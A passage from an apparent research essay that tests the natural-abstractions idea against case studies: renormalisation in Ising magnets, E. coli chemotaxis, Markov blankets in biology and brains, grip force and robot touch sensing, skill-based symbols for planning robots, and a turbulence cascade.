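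Gordon and colleagues also considered a penalty for each bit of memory used. The best summary then depends on the ratio between the value of a bit of information about the environment and the penalty for storing a bit. When this ratio is too low, the best summary is empty. The magnetisation becomes worth keeping at a ratio of about 23 for a buffer twice as long as the circumference, and about 111 for one three times as long. As the ratio rises further, the summary adds features one at a time. This fits Wentworth's suggestion that an agent's values select from a discrete set of abstractions that the environment supplies. Here an agent's trade-off between information and memory determines how many features it keeps, and the magnet determines which comes first.

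Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021), in *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation*, varied the buffer directly. They used 4 × 4 blocks in a 64 × 64 Ising grid, with buffers from zero to eight sites wide. The results depended on temperature:

- Below the critical temperature, the best summary carried exactly one bit about the environment, however wide the buffer. The bit records which way the magnet as a whole points.
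- Well above it, the information fell exponentially, and by a width of two sites they could detect none.
- At the critical temperature, it fell roughly as the width to the power −0.09, so doubling the buffer lost only about 6%.

The nested reply handles the first two cases easily. Once the buffer is wider than the correlation length, moving it further out makes no difference, so agents at many different distances share the same summary, which contains one bit in a cold magnet and nothing in a hot one.

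The critical magnet is a harder case because its correlation length is infinite on an infinite grid. Patches of aligned spins come in every size, with smaller patches inside larger ones, so there is no scale gap. But the magnet looks statistically the same at every scale, so magnetisation is the best summary at each. Two agents at different distances will measure it over blocks of different sizes and get different values, yet either could easily understand what the other is measuring. A shared concept apparently doesn't require a scale gap if the system is self-similar. Few systems have this property so exactly, and the magnet has it only at its critical temperature.

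The best one-bit summaries don't always nest either, which is a mild form of the problem with approximate summaries. Gökmen and colleagues found that with a narrow buffer, the best summary favours the edge of the block both slightly above and slightly below the critical temperature. As the buffer widens, the two summaries become different, and the colder magnet's summary moves towards an equal vote by all 16 spins. We can't always work out the majority of all 16 spins from the majority of the 12 edge spins. For example, if seven edge spins point up and five point down, four downward spins in the middle make the overall majority down. This rarely happens in a cold magnet, because nearly all the spins agree.

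### Which results depend on the scheme?

A similar dispute to the one over coarse-graining a gas arises for a magnet. Someone chooses the size and shape of the blocks, the rule for replacing them, and the number and kind of new variables. Gökmen and colleagues acknowledge that renormalisation with blocks involves "ad-hoc choices". If different choices gave different answers about what matters at large scales, those answers would reflect the physicist as well as the magnet.

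Lenggenhager and colleagues point out that no single rule works for every system, and that keeping only a fraction of the spins fails even for the two-dimensional Ising model. Each round introduces couplings between ever more spins, so the description gets more complicated. Machta and colleagues could still use this rule because they didn't try to write down a theory of the remaining spins alone. They only asked what those spins reveal about the original parameters, and found that they reveal field and temperature, as standard renormalisation predicts. A scheme that doesn't produce a simple theory can therefore still identify the parameters such a theory would need.

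Other evidence suggests that the main results don't depend on the scheme. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's program, using a rule it had learned from samples, located the critical temperature to within 1%. It also estimated the exponent for the growth of the correlation length as 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1. Raju and colleagues showed that the distinction between relevant and irrelevant parameters stays the same however we write the parameters, so two physicists who describe the same couplings differently will still agree on it.

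Koch-Janusz and Ringel go further and argue that an exact renormalisation step preserves critical behaviour whatever the rule. This is plausible for rules that keep some information about the relevant quantities, but it can't be true of every rule. If each block were replaced with a coin toss, the new variables would contain no information about the magnet.

Lenggenhager and colleagues offer a way to choose among the rules. They proved that if the new variables keep all the information each block had about its environment, renormalisation doesn't lengthen the range of the interactions. A perfect summary may not exist for a given block size and type of variable, but in the simpler magnets they studied, rules that kept more of this information also led to simpler interactions. This makes the choice of rule much less arbitrary, because how well each rule does depends on the magnet.

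Still, lowering the resolution in an unusual way can change what survives. In an example from *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry*, readings follow a bell curve, and we record only whether each one falls above or below the expected centre. This single bit keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about the curve's position and none about its width, since half the readings fall on each side however wide the curve is. Someone who recorded the hopping particles this way could measure their drift but not their diffusion constant, no matter how many particles they watched, and this loss has nothing to do with time or distance.

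*Informational and algebraic renormalization group* (2026) proves that the information discarded from a detailed state can only grow from one coarse-graining to the next, provided that the two are compatible. They are compatible if the coarser one discards everything the finer one does. If someone works out the best reference description separately at each scale, the descriptions may not be compatible, and the theorem no longer guarantees the result.

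The information-based methods also still require a choice, but a different one. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) explains that in most versions of renormalisation, someone must decide in advance how to order a system's patterns of variation, for example from short wavelengths to long ones. In the newer methods, someone must decide what the summary should predict. Gordon and colleagues accept that relevant features make sense only "relative to the task at hand". Predicting everything beyond a buffer is only one possible task, though it is an obvious one for a physicist and suits Wentworth's argument.

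Koch-Janusz and Ringel's comparison shows how much the task matters. They trained a standard neural network to reproduce samples of the dimers with the added pairs of spins. When the network had only a few units, it used them to represent the pairs and left out the dimers, the opposite of what their program had done with the same data. Scale explains part of the difference, because a network that has to reproduce its input works at the shortest possible range. But both the network and the program had little memory and were given the same region of the same system, and the dimers did not determine which task each had.

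## A bacterium following a chemical gradient

A bacterium searching for food already has a task, since it does better if it swims to where nutrients are more concentrated, whereas someone studying a magnet has to decide what a summary should predict. Bacteria were also aysja's example of agents that work at close range. Biologists have measured this swimming in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* closely enough to show what a cell responds to.

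### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* is a rod about one micrometre wide and two long. It swims roughly straight for about a second, which biologists call a run, and then tumbles, which points it in a new and largely random direction. It can't steer towards food, but it can put off the next tumble while conditions are improving. This behaviour, *chemotaxis*, has four steps:

1. Molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, bump into the cell and bind to receptors that sit close together on its surface.
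2. The binding makes an enzyme attached to the receptors, the kinase CheA, less active.
3. An active kinase switches on a messenger protein that makes the cell's motors more likely to start a tumble. When the kinase is less active, runs last longer.
4. Over the next ten seconds or so, the cell resets the kinase to its usual activity, even if the attractant is still there.

Because of the reset, the cell responds to changes in concentration more than to the concentration itself. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) model the kinase's activity using the difference between two running averages of the rate at which molecules arrive, one over a small fraction of a second and the other over several seconds. If the short average is higher than the long one, the cell has probably been swimming towards a higher concentration, and it tends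 to keep going.

A bacterium detects a gradient better by comparing concentrations at two moments than by comparing them at its two ends. If the concentration rises by 2% every tenth of a millimetre, it differs by only 0.04% between the cell's ends but changes by 0.3% over a run of 15 micrometres. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) explains that random rotation changes the cell's direction before it can measure the 0.04% difference reliably.

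### Concentration is an average

A concentration of one micromolar (a millionth of a mole per litre) is about 600 molecules per cubic micrometre of water. Molecules wander in and out at random, so this number varies by about √600, or 25, which is 4%. Even a perfect list of the molecules around the cell at one moment could not be used to detect a 0.3% change.

Averaging over time gives a much better estimate. Howard Berg and Edward Purcell worked out how much better in 1977, and a rough version of their argument needs only a few lines. Let a be the size of the cell, c the concentration and D the diffusion constant, which describes how fast the molecules spread out. At any moment there are about ca³ molecules around the cell. Diffusion replaces them with new ones in a time of about a²/D, so over a sensing time T the cell can make about TD/a² separate counts. Altogether it can count about DacT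 molecules, which leaves a relative error of roughly

1/√(DacT).

For aspartate, D is about 800 square micrometres per second. With a cell one micrometre across, a concentration of one micromolar and a sensing time of one second, the total is about 480,000 molecules and the error is about 0.14%. Quadrupling the sensing time would halve the error.

The concentration that a cell responds to is therefore a summary, averaged over the cell's surface and its sensing time. It leaves out where each molecule was and which ones arrived. Those details also go out of date quickly, because diffusion replaces the molecules around the cell in about a millisecond, whereas the kinase takes about 50 milliseconds to respond and a run lasts about a second. So even at the cell's surface there is a scale gap, which the nested reply depends on. The chemicals are close to the cell in space, as aysja said, but their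 detailed arrangement changes long before the cell responds.

Even a cell with perfect receptors would summarise what it detects. Mattingly and colleagues worked out how a cell can best use the arrivals of individual molecules to estimate how fast the concentration is changing along its path. In shallow gradients, the best estimate is a weighted sum of past arrivals. At one micromolar, about 120,000 molecules reach the patch of receptors each second, and the ideal cell would reduce the record of their arrivals to one continually updated number. Any other agent with the same patch of receptors, way of moving and task would do best to compute the same number.

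### A hundredth of a bit per second

Real cells navigate using very little information. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information the kinase's activity carries about the changes in concentration that a swimming cell meets. They first tracked cells in a uniform solution to work out what changes the same movements would produce in a gradient. They then held 442 cells still, raised and lowered the concentration of a relative of aspartate by 10% ten times each, and recorded how the kinase responded. Fluorescent labels on two of the cell's proteins showed the kinase's activity in single cells. Finally, they recorded how much that activity fluctuated in 262 cells at a constant concentration.

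In a gradient like the one above, their figures give about 0.009 bits per second. A cell would need one bit per run, or roughly one bit per second, to know for certain whether it is swimming up or down the gradient. It gets about a hundredth of that. A hundredth of a bit about a coin flip is enough to guess the result correctly about 56% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

The bacterium uses the information it has efficiently. Mattingly and colleagues derived the maximum speed at which any cell that runs and tumbles could climb a gradient with a given rate of information. The cells they tracked in real gradients climbed at about 66% of that maximum. In the example gradient, the cells' speed would be about a millimetre every 20 minutes.

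Berg and Purcell had suggested that the random arrival of molecules limited how accurately the cell could sense. They calculated that a cell could, in principle, measure the change in concentration over one run with an error smaller than the change, and concluded that the machinery of chemotaxis was nearly optimal. The 2024 study tested this by comparing the information in the kinase's activity with the information in the arrivals themselves. The team repeated the single-cell measurements at 0.1, 1 and 10 micromolar aspartate. In very shallow gradients, the kinase's activity carried at best about 1.4% of the information available at the surface. This rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered, because even a poor sensor can easily detect a strong signal. Most of the noise in the kinase's activity came from inside the cell, in slow fluctuations lasting about nine seconds. The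 published version of the work, *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (Kamino, 2026), reports the same hundredfold gap.

An earlier study estimated that a marine bacterium, *Vibrio ordalii*, performs within a factor of about six of the physical limit. Mattingly and colleagues argue that this study assumed the cell starts measuring afresh every 0.1 seconds. The bacterium keeps its direction for about 0.45 seconds, and averaging over that time would make the ideal cell's signal-to-noise ratio about 90 times higher. If so, *V. ordalii* is also a long way from the limit.

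Endres finds the result compelling, but it relies mainly on information theory, and he wants to see biochemically detailed simulations. He also doubts that cells need much more information. In the team's own simulations, an ideal cell that used every arrival climbed only a few times faster than a real one. Noise may even help by producing occasional very long runs, which are useful for exploring when food is patchy.

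### What the cell's body decides

The measurements support the nested reply's claim that an agent at very close range uses a summary. They give less support to the idea that the world alone determines the summary, because much of the summary depends on the cell.

The averaging time is an example. In shallow gradients, the signal-to-noise ratio of the arriving molecules grows with the cube of how long a cell keeps its direction. *E. coli* keeps its direction for about 1.2 seconds, so at the same swimming speed and arrival rate its ratio would be about 18 times *V. ordalii*'s. The best weighting of past arrivals depends on the same time, so two cells of different species could be side by side with perfect receptors and still do best to average over different periods. Physics limits how long a cell can keep its direction, since collisions with water molecules turn any small swimmer. But that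 time also depends on the cell's size, the length of its runs and how sharply it turns when it tumbles, all of which evolution produced.

The cell's tolerance also comes from its biology. An ideal cell would use about a hundred times as much information as a real one, though both meet the water at the same surface. Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons. The receptors have to work over a wide range of concentrations, and receptors for amino acids, sugars and other nutrients share the same cluster. The benefit of more accurate sensing might also not justify the resources it takes, particularly because groups of migrating bacteria create steep gradients that are easy to follow. The Dutch research council, NWO (2015), had earlier described a theory in which a cell needs time, energy and proteins to average its past measurements, and whichever is scarcest limits its accuracy.

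A cell without aspartate receptors would not detect the gradient, like the observer in the box-of-gas example who has no isotope detector. A cell that needed to stay at a particular concentration would have to track the level as well as its rate of change. Once someone specifies the surface, receptors, movement, task and tolerance, physics determines the best summary. Specifying only a duration and a distance would not be enough to determine it.

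### Boundaries within boundaries

Many of the trillions of cells in a human body respond to chemicals at their surfaces much as *E. coli* does, while the person as a whole responds to things across the room. If cells, organs and people each have a boundary of their own, then on the nested reply that boundary is a natural place to look for each agent's summary.

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) proposes such an arrangement. It uses the free-energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which treats anything with a lasting boundary as if it were predicting its surroundings and acting to make the predictions come true. The paper divides the boundary into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Cells, each with such a boundary, can form an organ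 with a larger one, and organs can form an organism with a larger one still.

The reason to expect boundaries resembles the first premise of the argument from distance. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) argues that if things influence one another only through short-range forces, distant things must be independent given whatever lies between them. Kirchhoff and colleagues add that processes inside the parts are fast, that the collective behaviour of the whole is slow, and that the whole constrains what its parts do. For example, a cell can divide in a day while its organ lasts for decades.

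Agents at different levels can also have different reach. Bennett (2024), in *Meat Meets Machine! Multiscale Competency Enables Causal Learning*, describes how cooperating cells form networks that can sense a larger region than any single cell can. He cites cancer as a failure of this arrangement, in which cells cut off from the group's signals go back to pursuing their own goals. Tumour cells have the same kind of surface as their neighbours, so a surface boundary does not by itself determine which goal a cell's summary serves.

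The proposed boundaries can extend beyond the skin. The water boatman, an insect, breathes underwater from air bubbles that it traps with tiny hairs. Kirchhoff and colleagues count the bubbles as part of its boundary because the insect needs them to stay alive. This seems reasonable for an account of survival, but someone predicting how the insect's muscles respond to its nerves would draw the boundary elsewhere.

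The definition is also very broad. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam affect each other only through the beam, so the beam is a boundary between them, and each clock counts as predicting the other in a minimal sense. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that can choose among actions according to their likely consequences. They acknowledge that their paper doesn't show nested boundaries forming on their own, and refer to separate simulations for that.

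### Grouping a brain from the bottom up

In *Parcels and particles*, Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2021) looked for nested boundaries in functional MRI data from one person watching moving dots. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood flow that accompany nerve activity. They began with 1,024 small patches covering nearly the whole brain and estimated how strongly each patch's activity influenced the others.

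A program then chose the patch with the strongest connections as the inside of a group and added the patches that formed its boundary. It repeated this with the remaining patches until every patch belonged to a group. To move up a scale, it discarded the insides, since groups affect one another only through their boundaries. It then summarised each boundary by a few patterns of activity, dropped those that died away within about a second, and used the rest as the starting variables for the next round.

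The 1,024 patches became 57 groups, then five, then one. The 57 groups were roughly the size of the areas that anatomists distinguish by cell structure, and the five were roughly the size of the brain's lobes. Activity typically took about one second to fade at the smallest scale and five to ten seconds at the scale of the lobes.

This looks like what the nested reply predicts, with each scale keeping a smaller and slower summary of the one below. But Friston and colleagues point out that the method guarantees that activity slows, because it discards the fastest patterns at each step, so the slowing is poor evidence that the brain has gaps between its scales. The resemblance to known anatomy is better evidence, though it comes from one person doing one task.

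### Do the boundaries belong to the model?

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this literature mistakes features of a model for features of the system being modelled. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s as a feature of diagrams of variables, and a modeller chooses which variables to include. Treating a blanket as a physical boundary, such as a cell membrane, therefore requires further assumptions.

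To find a blanket, someone first has to assume which variables are inside it. In a 2013 paper, Friston simulated particles in a "primordial soup". He defined the eight most densely connected particles as the interior, then identified a ring of boundary particles that appeared to surround them. He also counted only the electrochemical influences between particles and ignored the mechanical forces, without giving a reason.

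Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex to illustrate another problem. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, nerve cells in the spine fire and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, by sending a command from the brain to the same cells. In a diagram of causes and effects, a variable's Markov blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. If we take the brain's command as the inside, the doctor's hammer is part of the patient's boundary, because the hammer and the command both act on the spinal cells. We could treat the spinal cells as the inside instead, but then anyone else who moved the leg would become part of the boundary.

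Adding detail to the diagram doesn't settle the matter, because there may always be a cause closer to the inside. The retina is closer to the brain than the object a person sees, and the chemicals at the nearest nerve junction are closer still. In *E. coli*, the arriving molecules and the kinase are only a few dozen nanometres apart, but in shallow gradients about 99% of the relevant information is lost between them. The nested reply's fifth premise refers to "the boundary where the two meet", which could mean either the arriving molecules or the kinase.

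Some proponents now make more modest claims. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* describes the free-energy principle as a way to model things that look as if they infer the properties of their surroundings. In *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, the choice of boundary depends on what we are interested in. For a brain, the boundary is the sense organs and muscles, and for a bacterium, it is the membrane and protein filaments. These claims are easier to defend, but they leave the choice of system to the investigator.

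A choice of model can still be right or wrong about the world. Mattingly and colleagues treated the kinase as a boundary between the gradient and the cell's motors, which implied a maximum climbing speed. If much more information had reached the motors by some other route, the cells could have climbed faster. The cells stayed below the limit, which is some evidence that the boundary was in a sensible place. Bruineberg and colleagues also accept that some models explain data better than others, but they add that the best model depends on what was measured. For example, a brain scan that averages over thousands of neurons can't show single neurons firing.

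*Markov blankets in the brain* (Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues, 2021) applies the same kind of boundary to single neurons, brain regions and brain-wide networks, so the approach does not require one privileged scale. But even at a fixed scale, there can be many ways to group the parts. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that any system of this kind has "a vast number" of possible groupings, and that starting from a different patch or choosing a different number of patches for each interior would change the result. They suggest either searching for a best grouping, if there is one, or comparing many groupings and keeping the features that recur. The second option would be a good test of the nested reply, because features that survived different starting points would depend less on the person who chose those points.

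## A hand lifting a cup

A bacterium deals with its food at a single surface, whereas a person picking up a cup works at two ranges within about a second. To choose the cup and reach for it, she needs its position and its rough size and shape, which she can see from across the table. To hold it, she needs to know how heavy and slippery it is, and whether it has begun to slip. She can learn most of this only through her fingertips. According to the nested reply, touch gives her a summary just as sight does, but for a smaller neighbourhood.

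### How hard to grip

A person lifting a cup has to grip it hard enough not to drop it, but not so hard that it might break. To study how people find the right force, Johansson and Westling (1984), in *Roles of glabrous skin receptors and sensorimotor memory in automatic control*, asked nine people to lift a small object between finger and thumb, hold it for ten seconds and put it back. The object usually weighed 400 grams, and the discs they touched were sandpaper, suede or silk. The experimenters kept changing the discs, in light too dim to see which material was in place. Gauges recorded the grip force, which squeezes the object, and the load force, which lifts it.

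If each finger presses with grip force G, friction lets it support a load of up to μG, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the skin and the surface. Two fingers can therefore hold a load L only if

G/L ≥ 1/(2μ).

A 400-gram cup weighs about 3.9 newtons. If μ is 1, each finger has to press with at least 2.0 newtons, and if μ is 0.4, with at least 4.9. Johansson and Westling measured the minimum directly by having people slowly spread their fingers until the object fell.

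During a lift, the grip force and the lifting force rose together in a nearly constant ratio. The ratio of grip to lift was highest for silk and lowest for sandpaper, and in each case it stayed a little above the minimum needed to prevent slipping. This safety margin typically means people grip 10 to 40% harder than they must. With a heavier object, the forces rose for longer but the ratio hardly changed. It also changed little when a rubber band pulled on the object or when people used their other hand to place a ball on it.

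When the surface changed, people at first used the force that had suited the previous one. About 0.1 seconds after contact, the force began to adjust to the new surface. Sometimes this correction was too small and the object slipped slightly. The ratio then rose within 60 to 80 milliseconds and stayed higher for the rest of the lift, although people rarely noticed the slip.

Three participants repeated the lifts with numb fingers and no longer adjusted their grip to the surface. Silk usually slipped at first, and no automatic correction followed even when their fingers slid off. They coped by deliberately squeezing harder, and then gripped every surface that hard. Numbing only the skin of the fingertips had the same effect.

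### One number for a rough surface

*Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction* explains that friction comes from forces between skin and surface at the scale of micrometres. Yet the largest load a finger can hold is the grip force times one coefficient. The coefficient gives the combined effect of the hundred million square micrometres in each square centimetre of contact, but not which bumps carry the load. Johansson and Westling found it fairly constant for loads between 80 and 780 grams, so the same number works for an empty cup and a full one. This fits the nested reply well, since the fine detail averages out across a fingertip.

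People adjusted their grip to the friction rather than to the texture, which they can also feel. Johansson and Westling tested this by comparing lifts before and after people washed their hands. Washing removed sweat and so lowered the friction, while the texture of the discs stayed the same.

In *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, Willemet, Roël and colleagues (2024) changed the friction of an object while twenty people held it and watched a nature documentary. Vibrating the object's glass sides about 30,000 times a second, too fast for anyone to feel, made them more slippery within 20 milliseconds. When friction fell, people gripped harder after a median of 274 milliseconds, even though the object had not measurably moved. Only a few noticed a change, which they described as moisture.

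When friction rose, however, they did not loosen their grip in the following eight seconds. Willemet and colleagues suggest that this is because lower friction lets stretched skin spread out, which nerves can detect, while higher friction only locks the skin where it already is. A person's estimate of friction can therefore be out of date even while she is touching the cup.

Some people hardly need to estimate friction. Only 11 of the 20 matched their grip to it before the object left its support, and another eight gripped hard enough for either condition. With a large enough safety margin, a summary can leave out friction, which is another case where how much a summary contains depends on the tolerance.

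The evidence that grip follows friction is much stronger than the evidence for any one mechanism by which the nervous system estimates friction. Willemet, Kanzari and colleagues (*Initial contact shapes the perception of friction*, 2021) found that the way skin stretches at first touch, before any sideways force develops, contributes to the sense of slipperiness. Afzal (2024) reports that slips of less than a millimetre within the area of contact also help. But in *Open-Source Instrumented Object to Study Dexterous Object Manipulation*, skin strain correlated only weakly with changes in grip for most participants.

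The hand-washing result also complicates the nested reply. Washing changed the coefficient of friction even though the discs stayed the same, because friction depends on both surfaces. A description of the cup alone therefore can't supply the coefficient. The cup does determine the friction for each condition of the skin, and everyone with similar fingertips can share that knowledge, but a gripper with rubber pads would need different numbers.

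### Sight and touch in robots

Engineers can add or remove a robot's sense of touch and see what difference it makes. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 trials with a robot arm that had learned from human demonstrations. The arm always had cameras that viewed the wider scene, and the researchers varied whether it also had a camera on its wrist and touch-sensitive pads on its gripper.

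The robot succeeded in placing a rigid block in a box in 60% of trials, with or without touch. The block's position and shape are nearly enough for this task. Touch helped much more with tasks that depended on hidden or continuing contact.

| Task | Neither wrist camera nor touch | Wrist camera only | Touch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
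| Inserting a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

The advantage of touch over the wrist camera was statistically significant for the bag and the whiteboard, but not for the plug. The study used one robot, one type of touch sensor and one training run for each condition. Its results suggest that the robot, like a person, relies on sight to reach an object and on touch after contact.

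Other recent tests gave mixed results. In *ViTacWorld* (2026), a robot with touch did better than one without on all four tasks at every stage of training. In an early evaluation for *FELT* (2026), a robot fitted one cup inside another in 7 of 20 attempts with touch and 5 of 20 without, a difference too small to mean much. *Visuo-tactile Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation with Auxiliary Tactile Dynamics Prediction* (2026) reports that adding touch alone lowered the success rate from 42.7% to 33.7%. When the robot also learned to predict how the touch signals would change, the rate rose to 59.0%. So even when useful information is present at the boundary, an agent can still have to learn what to keep.

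Two methods that used touch brought no meaningful improvement in *ContactBench 1.0* (2026). When the robot threaded a nut onto a screw, the back of its finger hit the object, where the fingertip sensors could not detect it. The nesting results assume that the near boundary encloses the whole system, but a real hand's fingertips touch only a few patches of a cup, so someone who feels the cup's friction may still have to look to find its handle.

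*OpenViTac* (2026) notes that earlier studies used different sensors, tasks and robots, so the contribution of touch is hard to compare across them. The numbers support the claim that close-range detail often matters, but they don't show how much it matters in general.

### The same cup for a different gripper

All these robots squeeze objects much as a hand does. An agent with a different *effector*, the part that acts on the world, can need different facts about the same cup.

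A very fine tip is the easier case for the nested reply. A needle one micrometre across touches individual bumps, so describing its contact requires their heights and slopes, and the average over a fingertip is of little use. The nested reply already predicts this need for more detail, because the needle has a smaller neighbourhood than the finger. A full map of the bumps, together with the properties of skin, would in principle determine the friction under a fingertip. The simple rule for friction may also fail for a very light touch. Johansson and Westling expected the coefficient to increase at low forces, where adhesion contributes more of the friction.

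Suction is harder to accommodate. Suppose the cup stands upside down and a gripper lifts it by its flat base with a suction pad 1.5 centimetres wide, about the width of a fingertip. If the pressure under the pad is half an atmosphere lower than outside, the pad can pull with about 9 newtons, more than twice the weight of a 400-gram cup. The lift depends on whether the base is smooth and airtight enough to keep the seal, and hardly at all on friction.

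A thin scratch across the rim of the pad can break the seal while barely changing the friction under a finger, and a film of oil can make the cup much more slippery while leaving the seal intact. So neither summary determines the other, even though both grippers touch areas of about the same size for about the same time. The summaries still overlap, like the views through the two windows of the house, because both grippers need the cup's weight and position. As with the bacterium, we can't tell from the scale alone what to keep, in this case friction or airtightness.

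### Symbols that come from skills

*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) made this kind of dependence precise for robots that plan. A robot's detailed state might consist of camera images and joint angles. A *symbol* names a set of these states, such as all those in which a door is open. A *skill* is a motor program, such as one for opening the door, that the robot can start only in certain states, called the skill's *precondition*.

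To check whether a plan is certain to run to the end, one can proceed like this:

1. Take the set of states the robot might be in at the start.
2. Check that the whole set lies inside the precondition of the first skill.
3. Work out every state the robot might be in after using that skill.
4. Check that this new set lies inside the precondition of the next skill, and continue to the end of the plan.

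Konidaris and colleagues proved that a robot can check whether it can carry out any given plan if it can represent the precondition of each skill and work out the skill's possible results. The robot also needs these abilities, because any correct test must accept exactly the plans it can carry out and so must impose the same conditions. The symbols for these preconditions and results are therefore a summary in Wentworth's sense, with the success or failure of plans as the target.

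If the skills change, the symbols can change even when the robot and its surroundings stay the same. In one of the paper's examples, a robot that can drive to the middle of each wall of a room needs symbols such as "at the left wall". If it can instead follow a wall until it reaches a corner or a door, it needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner".

Konidaris and colleagues also tested the theory on a two-armed robot that had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. The cupboard had a light, controlled by a switch, that was so bright the robot's camera could not detect the objects inside. The researchers supplied the skills, such as opening the cupboard, turning the switch and picking up the bottle. From 167 uses of these skills, the robot learned its own symbols, reducing depth images, joint angles and its position in the room to a few conditions such as "the cupboard is open".

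With these symbols, a standard planning program found plans for two tasks in 5 and 4 milliseconds. To move the bottle to the cupboard, the robot first opened the cooler, then went to the cupboard, turned off the light and opened the door. It then returned for the bottle, which it had left until last because it needed both arms to open the cupboard. The symbols were not perfect. For example, errors in compressing the images led the robot to expect that driving to the cupboard would occasionally flip the switch.

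Several of the conditions reflect the robot's body. The robot had to check the light before picking up the bottle from the cupboard because its camera failed in bright light. A robot that found the bottle by touch could have skipped this check. The robot also learned no separate symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard", because a bottle that was in neither the cooler nor the gripper had to be there. An agent with other places to put the bottle would need that symbol.

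The theory does not guarantee that every useful summary is small. Konidaris and colleagues point out that whether a robot can reach an object to grasp it may depend on the exact layout of everything in the way. That condition can be hard or even impossible to compute, and the same problem could easily arise with a cup on a crowded table.

### What the gripper contributes

Konidaris (2013), in *Robots, Skills, and Symbols*, concluded that no symbolic description of an environment can be correct without taking the robot's skills into account. This counts against the idea that the world alone supplies the summaries. He added that the skills and the environment together determine the symbols completely, so a designer has nothing to invent. Two robots with the same skills in the same room therefore need the same distinctions, whoever built them, which preserves much of the independence from the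 observer that the nested reply was meant to protect.

Some researchers work in the opposite direction, from symbols to skills. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) starts from known symbols and learns skills to fit them, while *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns symbols from demonstrations first and skills afterwards. So symbols don't have to be learned after skills. But a demonstration already contains the movements of some body, and a symbol such as "grasped" is of little use to a robot that can't grasp.

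A defender of natural abstractions could reply that capable agents acquire new tools, just as Wentworth argued that they outgrow their senses. People without suction pads on their hands have still learned which surfaces are airtight. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) describes a robot that repeatedly learns skills, builds symbols for them and uses those symbols to learn more abstract skills. Each new set of skills requires a new representation. An exact summary for an agent with both fingers and suction would have to show whether each plan using either gripper would work, so it would determine the summary for each gripper alone. Agents with many tools should therefore have more concepts in common, but only for the tools whose uses they share.

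Changing the effector from a fingertip to a needle mostly just selects a smaller scale, and the cup's surface determines what is there to find. Replacing fingers with suction changes what the summary has to predict, so the effector also helps define the summary. The contents still aren't arbitrary, because anyone can measure whether a given pad will seal on a given cup, even if they don't want to lift it. The best candidates for natural abstractions here are the cup's weight, position and rough shape, because lifting the cup with almost any effector depends on them. Friction and airtightness are equally real, but an agent has a reason to track them only if it has, or might acquire, an effector that depends on them.

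## A turbulent fluid, where no gap separates the scales

The nested reply depends on gaps in scale, like the one between a fingertip and the much smaller bumps on a cup's surface. A turbulent fluid has no such gap, because its eddies come in every size from the largest that the stirring creates to the smallest that friction allows.

### A chain with a gap

Wentworth and Lorell give a Markov chain with separated timescales as an example of a system that should have a natural latent. They suppose that over some number of steps, one part of the state almost certainly stays the same and the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The unchanged part should then be approximately a natural latent between the initial and final states.

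A chain with four states shows why. Suppose a fly lives in a house with two rooms, and in each room it can sit on the wall or on the window. Each minute it has a 1 in 4 chance of moving to the other spot in the same room and a 1 in 10,000 chance of flying to the other room, where it is equally likely to land on either spot.

| Minutes later | Chance that the fly is in the same room | If so, chance that it is on the same spot |
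|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50.05% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 50% |

When the two sightings of the fly are one minute apart, the room is not yet a natural latent for them, because they probably share the spot as well. From about six minutes to about a hundred, the room is a natural latent to within one percentage point, because either sighting reveals the room and nothing else connects them. At longer gaps, one sighting becomes less reliable for telling which room the fly is in at the other, and after about a month the two sightings have nothing in common.

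The room works for so long because we lose track of the fly's spot thousands of times faster than we lose track of its room. Suppose the fly had a 1 in 10 chance of changing rooms each minute. We would take about five minutes to lose track of its spot, and by then it would have a one-in-three chance of being in the other room, so the room would not be a good natural latent at any delay.

### Eddies of every size

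When wind blows over the ground, it creates large eddies. These break up into smaller and smaller eddies, passing energy down in size until viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, turns it into heat. Physicists call this the *energy cascade*. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, review the standard estimates, in which an eddy's speed grows as the cube root of its size and its turnover time as the two-thirds power. For a 10 m/s wind whose largest eddies are a kilometre across, these estimates give the following.

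| Size of eddy | Typical speed | Turnover time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 10 m/s | 100 seconds |
| 100 m | 4.6 m/s | 22 seconds |
| 10 m | 2.2 m/s | 4.6 seconds |
| 1 m | 1 m/s | 1 second |
| 1 mm | 0.1 m/s | 0.01 seconds |

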